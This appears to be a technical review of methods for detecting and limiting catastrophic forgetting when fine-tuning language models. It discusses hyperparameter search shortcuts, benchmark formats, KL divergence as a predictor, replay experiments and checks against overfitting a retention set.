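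On the bar exam, the search missed the best combination, a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 16. It would have tried 0.00005 next if the model had forgotten two points or less at 0.00003, so the model must have forgotten more than that. The search then moved to lower rates, even though the model gained more than it forgot at higher ones, because the two-point rule uses only forgetting to pick a direction. A developer who sees the target score still climbing could test one higher rate before moving to lower ones. Developers who care more about retention may not mind the miss, because the model forgot 9.9 points with the missed combination.

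The search also assumes that forgetting increases with the learning rate. This was broadly true in the sweep, but Ren and colleagues' base model followed instructions worse after training at the lower rate. Noise can also send the search in the wrong direction, because a model may forget 1.9 points under one seed and 2.1 under another.

The same paper marks a smaller sweep of eight combinations, four learning rates with two batch sizes each, for developers with limited resources. This sweep includes the best SFT settings for ToolUse and the bar exam, but not for Science, where the best learning rate, 0.00003, isn't one of the four.

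The small benchmark set and the search both look good in hindsight, but nobody has yet shown how well they work in advance. Joshi and colleagues had already trained and tested every model, so they looked up what each shortcut would have chosen. The search was also designed around patterns in the same sweep they used to evaluate it. Combining the two shortcuts, with three seeds per setting, would require about 15,600 validation answers per task instead of 206,000, but the researchers evaluated them separately. In combination, the small benchmark set could misjudge whether a model has passed the two-point threshold and send the search in the wrong direction.

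### Why the cheapest benchmarks can mislead

Multiple-choice tests take the least compute, because the program only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. But they also reveal the least damage from fine-tuning. At the highest learning rate in the sweep, scores fell by only 3 to 8 points, compared with about 20 to 49 on written responses.

The gap can be large at more moderate rates too. The SFT run chosen for the bar exam lost an average of 2.4 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA, almost all of it from TruthfulQA. But it lost 16.0 points on the five categories that require a written response. A developer who used only the four cheap tests and allowed a loss of up to three points could have accepted this model.

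One explanation, suggested by Lin and colleagues, is that short answers are easier to get right after a disruptive update. A model that has to write its answer can also fail by stopping too soon or ignoring the requested layout, and neither problem can occur when the program supplies the options.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal offer a different explanation in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026). They trained four instruction-tuned models on new documents, such as 5,000 synthetic news articles, and measured how much each ability declined. These losses had a correlation of about 0.9 with the gains each ability had made when the developers turned the pretrained model into an assistant. Instruction following, mathematics and programming had gained the most and lost the most, while scores on MMLU-Pro and the science test GPQA barely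 changed. They conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

The two explanations are hard to separate because most abilities that models learn late are tested with written responses. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats, which would help show whether a model has lost the knowledge or only has trouble producing it. In the meantime, developers can run a few benchmarks on the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of their model, if both are available, and monitor the benchmarks whose scores improved most.

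### Looking for warning signs during training

Detecting forgetting without testing prior capabilities would take even less compute, but Joshi and colleagues found that neither the distance the weights moved nor the training loss was a usable warning sign.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues claim to have found a measure that does predict forgetting. It is the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one on prompts from the target task:

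$$D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{target}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

A developer can estimate it without a benchmark of earlier abilities by having the starting model answer some of these prompts and comparing the probabilities that the starting and fine-tuned models assign to each answer. An answer whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05 contributes $\log 10$, or about 2.3, and the estimate is the average contribution over all the answers.

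Most of the evidence comes from a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. The researchers trained it further on the digits alone, in hundreds of runs with different methods and learning rates, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. A quadratic curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for curves based on different measures of weight change. For language models, the KL divergence curve explained 71%.

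These findings are consistent with those of Joshi and colleagues. Both groups found that movement of the weights is a poor guide, and Joshi and colleagues don't report tracking KL divergence. But a 71% fit doesn't show that KL divergence can identify the safest of several SFT runs. The fit includes both SFT and reinforcement learning runs, and the reinforcement learning runs tend to have both a small divergence and little forgetting. A curve can fit the combined runs well even if it ranks the SFT runs poorly.

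Other studies found a weaker link. Chen and colleagues estimated the same divergence from 100 examples per task and found a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting across models, methods and tasks, which means it accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.2-1B. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Target task | Training method | KL divergence | Loss on other tasks |
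|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | SFT on the starting model's answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | SFT on another model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| IFEval | SFT on another model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Countdown | SFT on another model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

On MMLU, the model with the larger divergence forgot less. Developers also can't apply a threshold from one task to another, because a divergence of 61 came with a 26-point loss on IFEval, while one of 71 came with no loss on Countdown.

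Padmanabhan and colleagues found a moderate link on one of their two datasets and often a negative one on the other, but each comparison had only six data points. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a clear link for evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights, but none for GRPO. The GRPO model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, stayed stable over a wide range of divergences, so there was little forgetting to predict. A test with written answers might have shown more forgetting.

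KL divergence may still help decide which runs to test first when the runs share a target task and a training method. Anyone who saved the models from a full sweep could check this with little extra compute, because they would already have the forgetting scores.

Some researchers look for early signs of forgetting instead. *TuneAhead* (2026) describes a short trial run followed by a test on one fixed, unrelated task, and calls early forgetting "surprisingly predictive" of later problems. Stopping a bad setting after the trial could save most of its training cost, and Joshi and colleagues saw catastrophic forgetting begin early in their sequential runs. But the early drop in Ren and colleagues' model was temporary, so a short trial would have rejected a good run. The test may also miss forgetting if fine-tuning barely affects the one task it uses.

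*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) proposes a signal based on the Lie bracket, which measures how much the result of two small updates depends on their order. In experiments with two tasks, it was the best signal for slow forgetting among those that didn't require old data. But it needs a summary of the earlier task, stored in advance, which someone who downloads a finished language model won't have. The paper also lists its scale and short task sequences (five tasks at most) as limitations.

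### Capabilities that nobody tested

Even a large test suite leaves out most of what a language model can do. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* tested whether protecting some abilities also protects others. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on C-STANCE and tried to limit forgetting through replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the training data. None of those examples came from the four benchmarks used to measure forgetting.

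Without replay, average accuracy on the four fell by 4.34 points. Replaying a single earlier task only reduced the loss to 3.99 points, but replaying four different tasks raised accuracy by 0.86 points. The gain on C-STANCE was nearly the same in all three cases. Replay can therefore preserve abilities it was not chosen to protect, but in this experiment it did so only when the replayed tasks were varied.

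Choosing among finished models protects earlier abilities less than replay does, because it doesn't train the model on the earlier tasks. The result is still a reason not to rely on one benchmark to measure retention. The abilities at risk can also change with the target task, so a small set of benchmarks that caught the main damage from one target task may miss it for the next. In the same study, training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions raised its SVAMP score by about six points, while training it on C-STANCE with the same settings raised it by about one.

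### Noticing overfitting to the retention set

A developer who compares many settings on a small retention set may choose one that does well only on that set. For example, the setting may have scored well by chance on those particular questions, and new questions from the same benchmarks will then show a larger loss. This seems to be a minor problem with 21 candidates, since Joshi and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used all the questions both to choose a setting and to report results.

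A more serious problem is that the chosen model may keep the tested abilities and lose others. A developer can check for this by leaving some benchmarks out of the selection and running them only on the starting model and the chosen one. A much larger loss on these extra benchmarks than on the retention set, like the SDFT run's loss on the bar exam, is worth investigating, though it doesn't prove that the selection caused the gap. To look for the cause, the developer can run the same extra benchmarks on models from a few rejected settings. If the gap is just as large in those models, the retention set was unrepresentative to begin with. If it appears mainly in the chosen model, the selection probably favoured a model that happened to suit the retention set.

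The extra benchmarks work as an independent check only once. If the developer changes the settings because of a bad result, those benchmarks have been used to choose the settings, and the next check needs new ones.

For abilities without a benchmark, the developer can give the starting model and the selected fine-tuned model the same sample of real user requests, then have someone read the pairs of replies that differ most. This may reveal a kind of damage that no one had thought to test for, though it doesn't produce a retention score.
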